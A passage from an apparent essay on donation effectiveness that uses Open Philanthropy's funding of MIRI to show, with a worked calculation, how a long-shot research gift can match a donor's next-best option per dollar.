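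MIRI's case is somewhere in between. Open Philanthropy had serious doubts about the work but still funded it, because research that will probably fail can be worth funding if success would be valuable enough. If the work has a 10 per cent chance of being worth 50 per dollar and is otherwise worth nothing, v is 5. With f = 0.1, r = 0.2 and a = 4, a gift is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4 per dollar, the same as the other donor's next-best project, even though hardly anyone else would have funded the work or done it.
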